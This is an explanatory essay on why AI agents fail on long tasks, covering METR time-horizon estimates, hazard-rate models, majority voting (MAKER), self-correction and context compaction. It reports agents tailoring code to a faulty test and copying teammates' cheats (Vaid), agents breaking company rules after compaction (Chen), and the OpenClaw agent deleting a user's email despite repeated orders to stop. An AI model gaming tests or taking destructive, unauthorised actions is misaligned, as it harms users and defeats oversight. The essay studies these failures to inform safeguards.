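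Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. In this model an agent has a constant *hazard rate*, which is the chance of failing at the next moment given no failure so far. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of succeeding at a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h).

This has the same form as p^t, but t counts minutes of human work instead of steps. The horizon h is the agent's half-life, by analogy with a radioactive atom, whose chance of decaying in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has lasted.

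The model predicts that doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. It also predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. This is roughly a third because an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three tasks has about a 50% chance of completing all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.5). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise.

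Human results did not fit the constant-hazard model. People succeeded on about half of the tasks at the 1.5-hour mark and were still above 20% at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the model predicts a success rate of 0.4%. Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the prediction for 6 hours, so the gap between people and the model is much larger than the paper suggests. Ord proposed that people may be better at repairing their mistakes, or that the data may mix people of different ability.

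The one-third rule fit poorly for agents too when applied to a later model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The half-life model predicts 93 minutes at 80%.

### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard extension of the constant-hazard model. It adds a shape parameter, which most authors call k. The letter b avoids confusion with the k in pass^k:

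S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^b).

If b is 1, this is the half-life model. If b is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if b is above 1, it rises. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, clustered around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. In February, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. Ord was persuaded because b was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, since adding a parameter always improves the fit.

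The change matters most for tasks far from the 50% horizon:

| | Constant hazard (b = 1) | Falling hazard (b = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success at a quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 74% |
| Success at four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% |
| 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/69 | 1/1,160 |

If an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours, meaning it completes half of tasks that long, its 99% horizon is three and a half minutes under a constant failure rate and 12 seconds under a Weibull model. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer. Ord concluded that horizons at 99% reliability are deeply uncertain, although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

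The shape of the curve also depends on how METR fits it. In a March research note, METR (2026) reported that its standard curve is highly sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. These failures flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both maximum corrections applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be about 188 minutes and its 80% horizon about 54 minutes, a ratio of 0.29, which is close to Ord's one third.

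A deeper problem, which Ord had raised in a footnote to the 2025 paper, is that METR compares short tasks with different, longer ones rather than recording when the agent fails during each task. If some tasks are riskier per hour than others, the average risk can appear to fall over time even when it is constant within every task.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% risk of failure in each hour of work, and half are hard, with a 50% risk. Neither risk ever changes:

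| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent risk in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 0.4% | 22% | 11% |

The apparent risk is calculated from the average column. Success drops from 70% to 53% between one and two hours, a relative loss of 24%. By eight hours, the apparent risk has fallen by almost two thirds, even though the agent hasn't become more reliable. Nearly all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones, so the apparent risk moves toward the easy tasks' 10%.

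*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that if an agent's 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, some mixture of tasks with constant risk will reproduce the curve exactly. So will a mixture of tasks in which the risk rises. More data of the same kind can't show whether the risk within tasks is falling, constant or rising, because all three can produce the same curve. Hamilton's fit correctly describes the average over METR's tasks, but it doesn't establish that agents get safer as they work.

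METR's own data contain such a mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. In the example above, the chance that two runs of a two-hour task both succeed is 0.81², or 66%, if the task is easy and 0.25², or 6%, if it is hard. The average is 36%, the same as the success rate of one run on a four-hour task. For any mixture of constant risks, two successes on the same task are as likely as one success on a task twice as long, provided the mix is the same at every length. If risk rises within tasks, the equivalent task is less than twice as long, and if risk falls, it is more than twice as long.

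Zhao applied this test to the individual runs METR has published. For the strongest models, the equivalent task was typically about 1.3 times as long in METR's older data and 1.4 times as long in the newer data. These figures point to rising risk. So does a study by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites, in which requiring four successes in a row shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.4. Constant risks would have shortened it by a factor of 4.

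The evidence for rising risk is still weak. In the older data, the five strongest models all had confidence intervals entirely below the factor of two, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at separate times. In the newer data, three of five did. But when Zhao used only the newer tasks whose human completion times were measured rather than estimated, none of ten models had an interval entirely below two. The test also assumes that long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard as short ones, which the data can't confirm.

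Even a clear result could have two explanations. Agents might become more error-prone as they work, as self-conditioning would cause, or long tasks might contain problems that are harder from the start, such as a design problem that careful execution alone can't solve. Telling these apart would require running agents many times on the first quarter, the first half and the whole of the same task. The running-sum experiment did something similar for addition, and the risk of error rose for models that didn't reason before answering. There is no good evidence that the risk falls over time in real agent work, so operators have no reason to relax monitoring after a smooth first hour.

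### METR's time horizons

Horizons at 50% have grown enormously. These estimates from 2026 have wide confidence intervals, and the interval gets wider as the horizon gets longer:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5 h to 66 h |

The figures in the first two rows come from the expanded set of 228 tasks that METR introduced in January, and they predate its March correction of an error in its fitting method. The last row shows the figure on METR's site in April, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). GPT-5 could chain two thousand additions, but it still failed about half of the tasks that took a person three and a half hours.

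The intervals are wide because METR had too few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the model's horizon at 80% success was about 4 hours.

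METR published a new edition with much longer tasks on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Progress was much weaker on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

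An agent with a one-week horizon can't necessarily run unattended for a week, because the horizon measures task difficulty and agents usually finish much faster than people do. METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but a long-running agent may well face a thousand one-hour jobs in a row, each building on files left by the last. If every job has to be right, p^t applies to the jobs, and a 90% chance of getting through all of them again requires a failure rate of about one in 9,500.

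### Real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. Work inside a company is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents complete tasks for the company's researchers:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures don't fit a single half-life either. The longer tasks take about twice as long as the shorter ones, so their success rate should be the square of the shorter tasks' rate, or 5% in March and 21% in October. The actual rates are much higher. The obvious explanation is a mixture of easy and hard work, because success also varied greatly with the kind of task. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

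The same flat curve means that agents are less reliable on short tasks, including the pieces of a long job that has been split up, than the half-life model predicts. Given the October figure for two-to-four-hour tasks, the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. Naam estimates it at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, and the OpenAI estimate already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

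Naam concludes that charts like METR's are badly misleading about real work. The gap between Mythos Preview's four hours and the OpenAI figure is large, but the two scales differ. METR times people who are new to a project, and an insider might do the same task up to ten times faster. A ten-fold correction would shrink four hours to 24 minutes, which is close to the OpenAI figure. The more serious difference is in what counts as success. A researcher can reject working code because it solves the wrong problem, which a test program would not detect.

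In the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Some of the agents' apparent endurance therefore comes from people catching errors before they spread.

### How far better models have solved the problem

Better models have reduced the error rate more than any other change so far. Lee reports that the 50% horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 less than three years later. Under the half-life model, this means the risk of failure per minute of human work fell by a factor of about 180. In the one controlled test, thinking also removed self-conditioning.

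Progress has been slower on real work than on METR's tasks. Applying the half-life model separately to each row of OpenAI's figures implies that the risk per hour fell by a factor of about 1.9 between March and October. At that pace the horizon doubles every seven or eight months, about half as fast as on METR's tasks. The true improvement could be greater, because researchers give agents harder work as they improve.

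If the hazard is constant, agents would have to cut their risk 69-fold, or halve it about six more times, to reach 99% success on tasks they now complete half the time. That would take almost two years at the pace of METR's benchmark and nearly four at the pace of OpenAI's research work. With Hamilton's falling hazard, it would take ten doublings of the horizon, or about three years even at the faster pace. METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon. It doesn't measure the 99% horizon, though, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

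Recovering from errors, which the p^t formula leaves out, can lengthen the horizon without better models. If a harness caught and repaired nine errors in ten before they did any damage, fatal errors would be a tenth as frequent and the horizon would be ten times longer. Model progress would take about a year to produce the same gain at the benchmark's pace, and two years at OpenAI's.

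## Correcting errors before they spread

The simplest way to catch an error is to do the work several times and compare the results. In 1952, von Neumann worked out how far this can go. He imagined running three copies of an unreliable machine on the same input and taking the answer that at least two of them gave. If each copy is wrong with probability η and the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong majority is

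3η² − 2η³.

Copies that are wrong 1% of the time produce a wrong majority about 0.03% of the time. In von Neumann's machines, the part that takes the vote can also fail, with probability ε. The chance of a wrong output is then

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If ε is 1/6 or more, repeated voting raises the error rate toward 50%. Below 1/6, the error rate settles a little above ε. With an ε of 8%, for example, it settles at about 10%.

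All of this depends on the copies failing independently. If the three always fail together, the majority is wrong as often as any one of them. Von Neumann also warned that a circuit whose output feeds back into its input can retain a mistake and keep repeating it, much like self-conditioning. He called his assumption of a constant error rate unrealistic, because a part's chance of failing may depend on its history.

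His method also needed far too many parts. Each stage of a calculation needed three copies of everything before it, so a calculation with 160 stages would have needed about 2 × 10^76. An agent's harness can avoid this by finalizing each step's result before it starts the next step. It can also count the votes with ordinary code, which makes ε practically zero.

### Voting on every step

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system like this, called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. The leading reasoning models of the time usually failed beyond five or six disks.

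MAKER handles each move as follows:

1. The program sends a model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It leaves out all earlier history.
2. The model responds with one move and the position that results.
3. If the response is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, the program discards it and asks again.
4. Otherwise, the response counts as a vote for that exact move and position.
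5. When one answer is k votes ahead of every other, the program accepts it and goes on to the next move.

Long responses are discarded because a model that uses many words for a simple move has usually become confused. About 1 in 1,000 responses of normal length was wrong, compared with about 1 in 10 of those longer than about 700 tokens.

To work out the chance of success, suppose each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k, and this sequence is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. Since every winning sequence has a mirror image like this, the chance of getting a step right is

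P_step = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The chance of getting all s steps right is P_step^s. For the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle, this gives:

| Accuracy of one vote | Required lead k | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 99.9% | 3.01 |
| 0.999 | 4 | 99.9999% | 4.01 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 98.9% | 4.08 |

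Without voting, even a model with 99.9% accuracy would have less than one chance in 10^455 of success. With voting, at 99% accuracy, raising the required lead from three votes to four takes a third more calls and makes success nearly certain instead of unlikely.

The number of calls per step grows slowly because each extra vote of lead divides the chance of a wrong step by p/(1 − p), which is 99 when p is 0.99. A task 99 times longer therefore needs a lead of only one more vote at each step. The required lead grows with the logarithm of s, so the total number of calls grows as s ln s. The votes on a single step can run in parallel, so the running time grows only in proportion to s.

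This works only if voting happens at every step. If a model with 99% accuracy on each move wrote out 1,000 moves per call, the program would get thousands of useless responses before one correct vote. The cost of the calls grows exponentially with the number of steps in each one.

### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that isn't trained to reason at length, and required a lead of three votes. By the formula, that lead gives a 95% chance of a perfect run if each vote has less than about a 1 in 274 chance of being wrong. All 1,048,575 moves in the run were correct, and the program settled the vast majority of them within the first few votes.

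Step 10,241 took 18 votes. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of one in 1,000, this would almost never happen, even in a million steps. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the published responses suggest that the model sometimes read one list from the wrong end. It concluded that the top disk on the peg was disk 14, when it was actually disk 2, and moved disk 13 there.

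Two wrong answers contained this same illegal move. One put disk 13 at the start of the list and the other put it at the end, so the program counted their votes separately. If these were the only wrong answers, a three-vote lead after 18 votes means that the right answer had 8 to 10 votes and the wrong answers had the rest. Had the program counted votes for moves alone, the right move would not yet have had a three-vote lead and might even have been behind. MAKER got this step right partly because the votes for the illegal move were split between two answers.

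The errors were not fully independent elsewhere either. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced one or two such steps in the whole run, but they found many more when they kept long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding these responses removed some of the shared errors, and this helped more than the small improvement in average accuracy.

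### Why most work is harder to vote on

Voting makes the most likely answer win, so it helps only if that answer is right. If a model is right 40% of the time on a step and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes produces the right result 23% of the time, and a lead of four only 16%. A high average accuracy can hide a weak step. If a model is nearly perfect on a million steps but only 60% accurate on one more, a lead of three gives the whole run at most a 77% chance of success.

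The puzzle also had several features that most tasks lack. The prompt supplied a complete strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The designers knew in advance what counted as a step. Every step had exactly one right answer, and the current position contained everything the model needed to find it.

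The agent fixing auth.ts has none of these advantages. It has to work out what the steps are, and what it learned from reading one file may matter ten steps later. Two correct fixes can also be worded differently, so a program checking for exact matches would count them as different answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but then the vote-counter can make mistakes too, so von Neumann's ε is no longer close to zero.

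In a small, early experiment on multiplication, agents worked without a supplied plan. They proposed ways to split each problem in two, and other agents voted on the proposals and the results. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. However, multiplication problems have a single correct answer and are easy to break into parts.

Voting helped much less on the running-sum task. Sinha and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B, an open model, answer each step several times without writing out its reasoning, and took the most common answer. This used about as many tokens as a single reasoned answer. Accuracy improved only slightly and stayed well below the same model's accuracy when it reasoned.

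They did not isolate the cause, but two are likely, given the conditions for voting to work. All the voters read the same history, including any earlier mistakes, so self-conditioning would push them toward the same errors. A model that can't do the sum without writing it out may also favor a particular wrong total, which voting would then select. MAKER avoided both problems because its model wrote out its reasoning and saw only the current position.

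### Checks from outside the model

The wrong move at step 10,241 put disk 13 on top of disk 2. A few lines of code could have rejected it without a vote, but MAKER's format check only checked that all 20 disks were present. When code can check a step, that is usually better than a vote, because the code isn't affected by the model's misreadings.

Coding agents can check their work with tests, and command-line agents can check *exit codes*, the numbers programs return when they finish. Zero normally means success and any other number means failure. An agent with feedback blindness ignores these signals. Researchers could test for this by changing a failed result to a pass, leaving the rest of the context alone, and comparing the agent's next action in each case. If the action is the same, the agent is blind to that result.

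Wang and colleagues adapt their rule about written diagnoses to each type of agent:

| Type of agent | What the harness requires |
|---|---|
| Coding | After a failed test, the agent must name the test, trace the cause and plan a fix before its next edit. |
| Command-line | After a non-zero exit code, the agent must write a diagnosis before its next command. |
| Screen-based | Before each action, the agent must write down what it expects to see. If the next screenshot doesn't match, it must find out why. |

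The screen-based rule is the most promising of the three because the agent predicts the result before seeing it. An explanation written afterward can be made to fit almost any result. But a vague prediction, such as "the page will change", is nearly always right, and comparing a prediction with a screenshot usually takes another model call.

Exit codes are an unreliable sign of error. The search program grep returns 1 when it finds no match, so under the command-line rule the agent would have to diagnose an ordinary result. A script that deletes the wrong folder may return 0, and the rule would let the agent continue.

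The coding rule would be stronger if the harness also undid any edit that left the named test failing. A poor diagnosis would then waste a step, but it wouldn't leave a bad edit for later steps to build on.

### When models correct their own errors

Even a perfect check only reveals that something is wrong, and the model still has to fix it. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, separates three abilities: noticing an error, locating it and correcting it. Li gave 500 of the harder problems from a set of grade-school math questions to three older models, collected their wrong answers, and asked each model to review its own:

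| Model | Wrong answers | Noticed the error | Corrected it in one review | Corrected it in up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

The ability to detect errors turned out to be quite separate from the ability to correct them. GPT-3.5 Turbo detected most of its wrong answers but corrected only about a quarter of them in one review. Claude 3 Haiku corrected more than it detected, presumably because solving the problem again sometimes gave the right answer even when it hadn't detected the error.

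Li's data don't establish the main claim, that stronger models are worse at correcting themselves because the few errors they make are deeper. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, and the confidence interval for its correction rate, 6% to 35%, includes the other two models' rates. The evidence that DeepSeek-Chat's errors were deeper comes from the models' own classifications of their mistakes.

Li also tested giving each model its own guess about where the error was. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 27% to 15% and Claude 3 Haiku from 29% to 13%, but DeepSeek-Chat rose from 17% to 27%, contrary to Li's statement that every model got worse.

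A bigger limitation is that Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100% for noticing errors. Asking for a review can also turn right answers into wrong ones. One review corrected five of DeepSeek-Chat's errors, so reviewing every answer would have lowered its accuracy if more than five of its 470 right answers, about 1%, had become wrong. The three-round figures are also optimistic for agents, because Li reports the highest correction rate reached in any round, and a working agent, which has no answer key, can't know when to stop.

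Newer models that reason before they answer don't necessarily benefit from being told to check their work. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total at every step, Qwen3's thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Gemma 3 models that wrote out their reasoning did better at first, but the checking filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then fell more sharply.

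A model reviewing its own answer usually has that answer in its context, so the review isn't an independent second attempt. An outside signal, such as the test results in the login example, gives the model new information. The evidence is thin, but it favors improving outside checks over telling an agent to be careful.

### When agents copy each other's errors

A second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if they fail independently, but still 10% if they miss the same ones. Wang and colleagues recommend using redundant agents, through methods such as majority voting, model judges and debates between models. They also ask how to assign roles so that the agents don't overlap. But agents with different roles may still make the same mistakes if they run the same model or read the same text.

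In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how strongly shared text can affect agents. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent again in every round. Each programming problem had one faulty test that a correct program always failed. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong value the test expected.

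Agents in a team could read a record of their teammates' code, which the harness labeled "accepted" if it passed the tests. In one experiment, adding a single cheating solution labeled "accepted" to this record raised cheating by GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86%. If three such agents were otherwise independent, von Neumann's formula implies that a majority would cheat about 2% of the time without the example and 95% of the time with it, so voting would reduce cheating in the first case and increase it in the second.

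The cheat gave the other agents a working method and apparent permission to use it. In another experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered this to 68%. So when the faulty test approved one bad program, it also encouraged other agents to cheat. Evaluators that judge an agent's changes to itself can fail in the same way.

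Vaid also tried an AI reviewer that read the code before it went into the record. It ran the same model as the workers and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This is good evidence that a model can catch violations as a reviewer that it might commit as a worker. The rejected cheats stayed in the record, though, and 59 of the 172 workers who saw them cheated. These results show that workers who share a record don't act independently, but they don't show that the reviewer was compromised.

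It is also hard to tell how much the rejected cheats contributed, because Vaid reports no comparison group for this experiment, and in others the same model cheated from almost never to 44% of the time without seeing a cheat, depending on the instructions and the team. The experiments that changed only one feature of the record are stronger evidence that agents copy each other.

When an honest agent warned the others about the faulty test in the team chat, the number of cheaters fell from 54 to 18 out of 84. Timing mattered, because 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

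Starting with a fresh context also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had an empty record.

Using different models may add some independence. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so resistance may vary among models from the same company.

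Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading. MAKER already keeps losing answers out of the next call. A team of agents could do the same by keeping rejected work in a log that only the operators can read.

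## When the history outgrows the context window

MAKER could leave the history out of every call because the model needed only the positions of the disks. Most agents need at least some of their history, and it keeps growing. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) uses three benchmarks, and on two of them an average run produces several hundred thousand tokens, more than many context windows can hold.

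A long history can cause three separate problems. It may not fit in the context window, the model may use it poorly even if it fits, or the harness may lose or distort something the agent needed when compacting it. A bigger window solves only the first problem.

### Running out of room

A summary of fixed size must eventually lose information as the history grows. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must remember a series of coin tosses. There are 2^n possible histories of n tosses, but a summary of B bits can take only 2^B forms. Once n is larger than B, at least two histories share the same summary. If someone asks about a toss that differs between those histories, the agent can't answer correctly in both cases.

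Real summaries behave much as if their size were fixed. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the position paper) lengthened the histories they compacted from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The summaries hardly grew, going from 672 to 857 tokens in one setup. At 100,000 tokens, the history was on average 182 times longer than its summary.

Losing part of the history, such as the results of coin tosses, does no harm if nobody asks about it later. *You don't need long context* argues that an agent can complete long tasks without keeping its whole history in context, provided it can look up the parts it needs.

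### Poor use of text that fits

Two studies from 2025 showed that models can fail well before the window is full. For *Context Rot*, the database company Chroma gave 18 models simple tasks with increasingly long inputs, and performance became less reliable even though the tasks got no harder. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several messages. Scores fell by an average of 39% compared with giving everything at once. The models tended to guess too early and stick to their guess. These conversations were short, so length alone can't explain the result.

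*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) shows how selective the damage can be. Serval had Qwen3 8B, a small model, keep a ledger for 400 steps without writing out any reasoning. Each record contained a code, two integers and a random string. The model had to write the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the integers and a copy of the string, or mark the record as a duplicate if the code had appeared before. The model's earlier answers stayed in the context, so keeping count only required adding 1 to the number on its previous line.

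The count was never wrong in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps. Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before each new record, and the count went wrong in all 20 runs. On one of the two machines used, 5,072 of the 8,000 lines had the wrong count. The model was no worse at the rest of the line, making errors in codes and sums on 0.58% of records with the block and 0.77% without it. At step 100, the block added about 800 tokens to a prompt of about 5,900, so the prompt still fit easily in the 40,960-token window.

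Relevant text also caused counting errors. Listing the codes seen so far cut errors in spotting duplicates to about a quarter, but it made the count go wrong in all 20 runs. The first counting error typically came at step 18, compared with step 114 for the irrelevant text.

Repeating the correct count prevented the errors. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant block, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs. When a line before every record stated the last valid count, the count failed in none. When filler text of the same length replaced that line, the count failed in 19. A single reminder after the first mistake was much less effective. Of the 15 runs that got one, only 4 recovered and stayed correct to the end.

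This result comes from one small model on one artificial task, and the experimenter supplied the correct count. A real harness that could supply the count wouldn't need the model to track it. The result is still useful to designers, who can move counters and checklists into ordinary code.

Stronger models seem to cope better with length. Salle and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, on reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and training small models. Scores were about the same whether the harness compacted the history at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because compacting later means a longer context to read but fewer summaries, and the two effects could cancel out. The highest threshold was only 38% of the window, and each configuration had just two runs per task.

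### What compaction loses

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) tests the summaries themselves. Its 200 tasks cover web research, software engineering and office work, and an agent had solved each one in three out of three runs. One model summarizes the history partway through a task, and a fixed agent continues from the summary, with the environment left as it was at that point. Across twelve summarizing models, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summarizer.

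Some of that drop would have happened without compaction. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task passes three runs in a row 73% of the time, so tasks chosen because the agent passed them three times in a row will include some that it would fail on the fourth. But this effect is unlikely to account for a drop of 43 points.

Salle and colleagues found far less damage from compaction. GPT-5.4 did no worse on runs with 16 or more compactions than on runs with few. Compaction clearly hurt only the older GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.38 on reproducing papers when the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it compacted at 260,000 or more.

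The difference is probably due to where the work is stored. An agent building a program can reread its code from disk after a summary, but in web research the findings may exist only in the context. The choice of summarizer also matters. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6's changed by less than the margin of error.

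Rules are usually not on disk either. The program-building task prohibited copying the original program, using the internet and submitting unoriginal work. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the harness explicitly instructed models to keep constraints. Opus 4.6 dropped about half a rule per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Some of the rise between the first and tenth summaries may come from the mix of models, because most of the later summaries come from the models that compact most often. Agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they began.

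Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary dropped 19% of them, but the losses were uneven:

| Kind of instruction | Dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

This is much better than the result in *Lost in Context Compaction*, where summaries kept only 17% of instructions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues mostly used smaller models, and inserted many of their instructions into long contexts made by joining separate conversations. The real sessions are a better guide to what users of coding agents can expect, but losing a third of all prohibitions is still a serious problem.

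*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break rules after their context is compacted. In one task, a company forbids email to outside addresses, and a user later asks the agent to send some. Across nine tasks and seven models, agents never broke the rule when they had the full context, but they broke it in 30% of runs after one compaction. To check the cause, Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and the model broke the rule 60% of the time. When Chen added the rule back to the same summary, the model never broke it.

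Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules but by only 6 for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as destroying a production database. Training provides some backup for general safety norms but none for a local rule about spending limits.

Chen kept the summaries very short, so the 30% is not an estimate for everyday use. In a separate test, violations fell from 28% to 7% as the summary limit rose from 15 words to 300. But repeated compaction increases violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

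Summaries can also add false claims. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) proposes checking whether each entry comes from a tool's output or from earlier accepted memory, and removing unsupported reasoning before the agent sees it. This could keep a wrong guess from being recorded as fact. But some reasoning is worth keeping. When Salle and colleagues removed all of GPT-5.4's reasoning before summarizing, its score on the papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43.

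### The OpenClaw email incident

In February 2026, an AI agent began deleting email belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can operate a user's computer and accounts.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshots. She had told the agent to check an inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The screenshots show the agent running commands to clear out old mail, one of them labeled a "nuclear option", while she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that she stopped the agent by killing all the processes on the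 machine.

Reports disagree about how much email Yue lost. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, says the agent deleted her entire inbox. Windows Central says it deleted hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it attempted to delete them. The "nuclear option" command targeted mail from before February 15 that wasn't on a keep list, which fits a partial deletion better. The command was meant to move the mail to the trash, so Yue may have been able to recover it.

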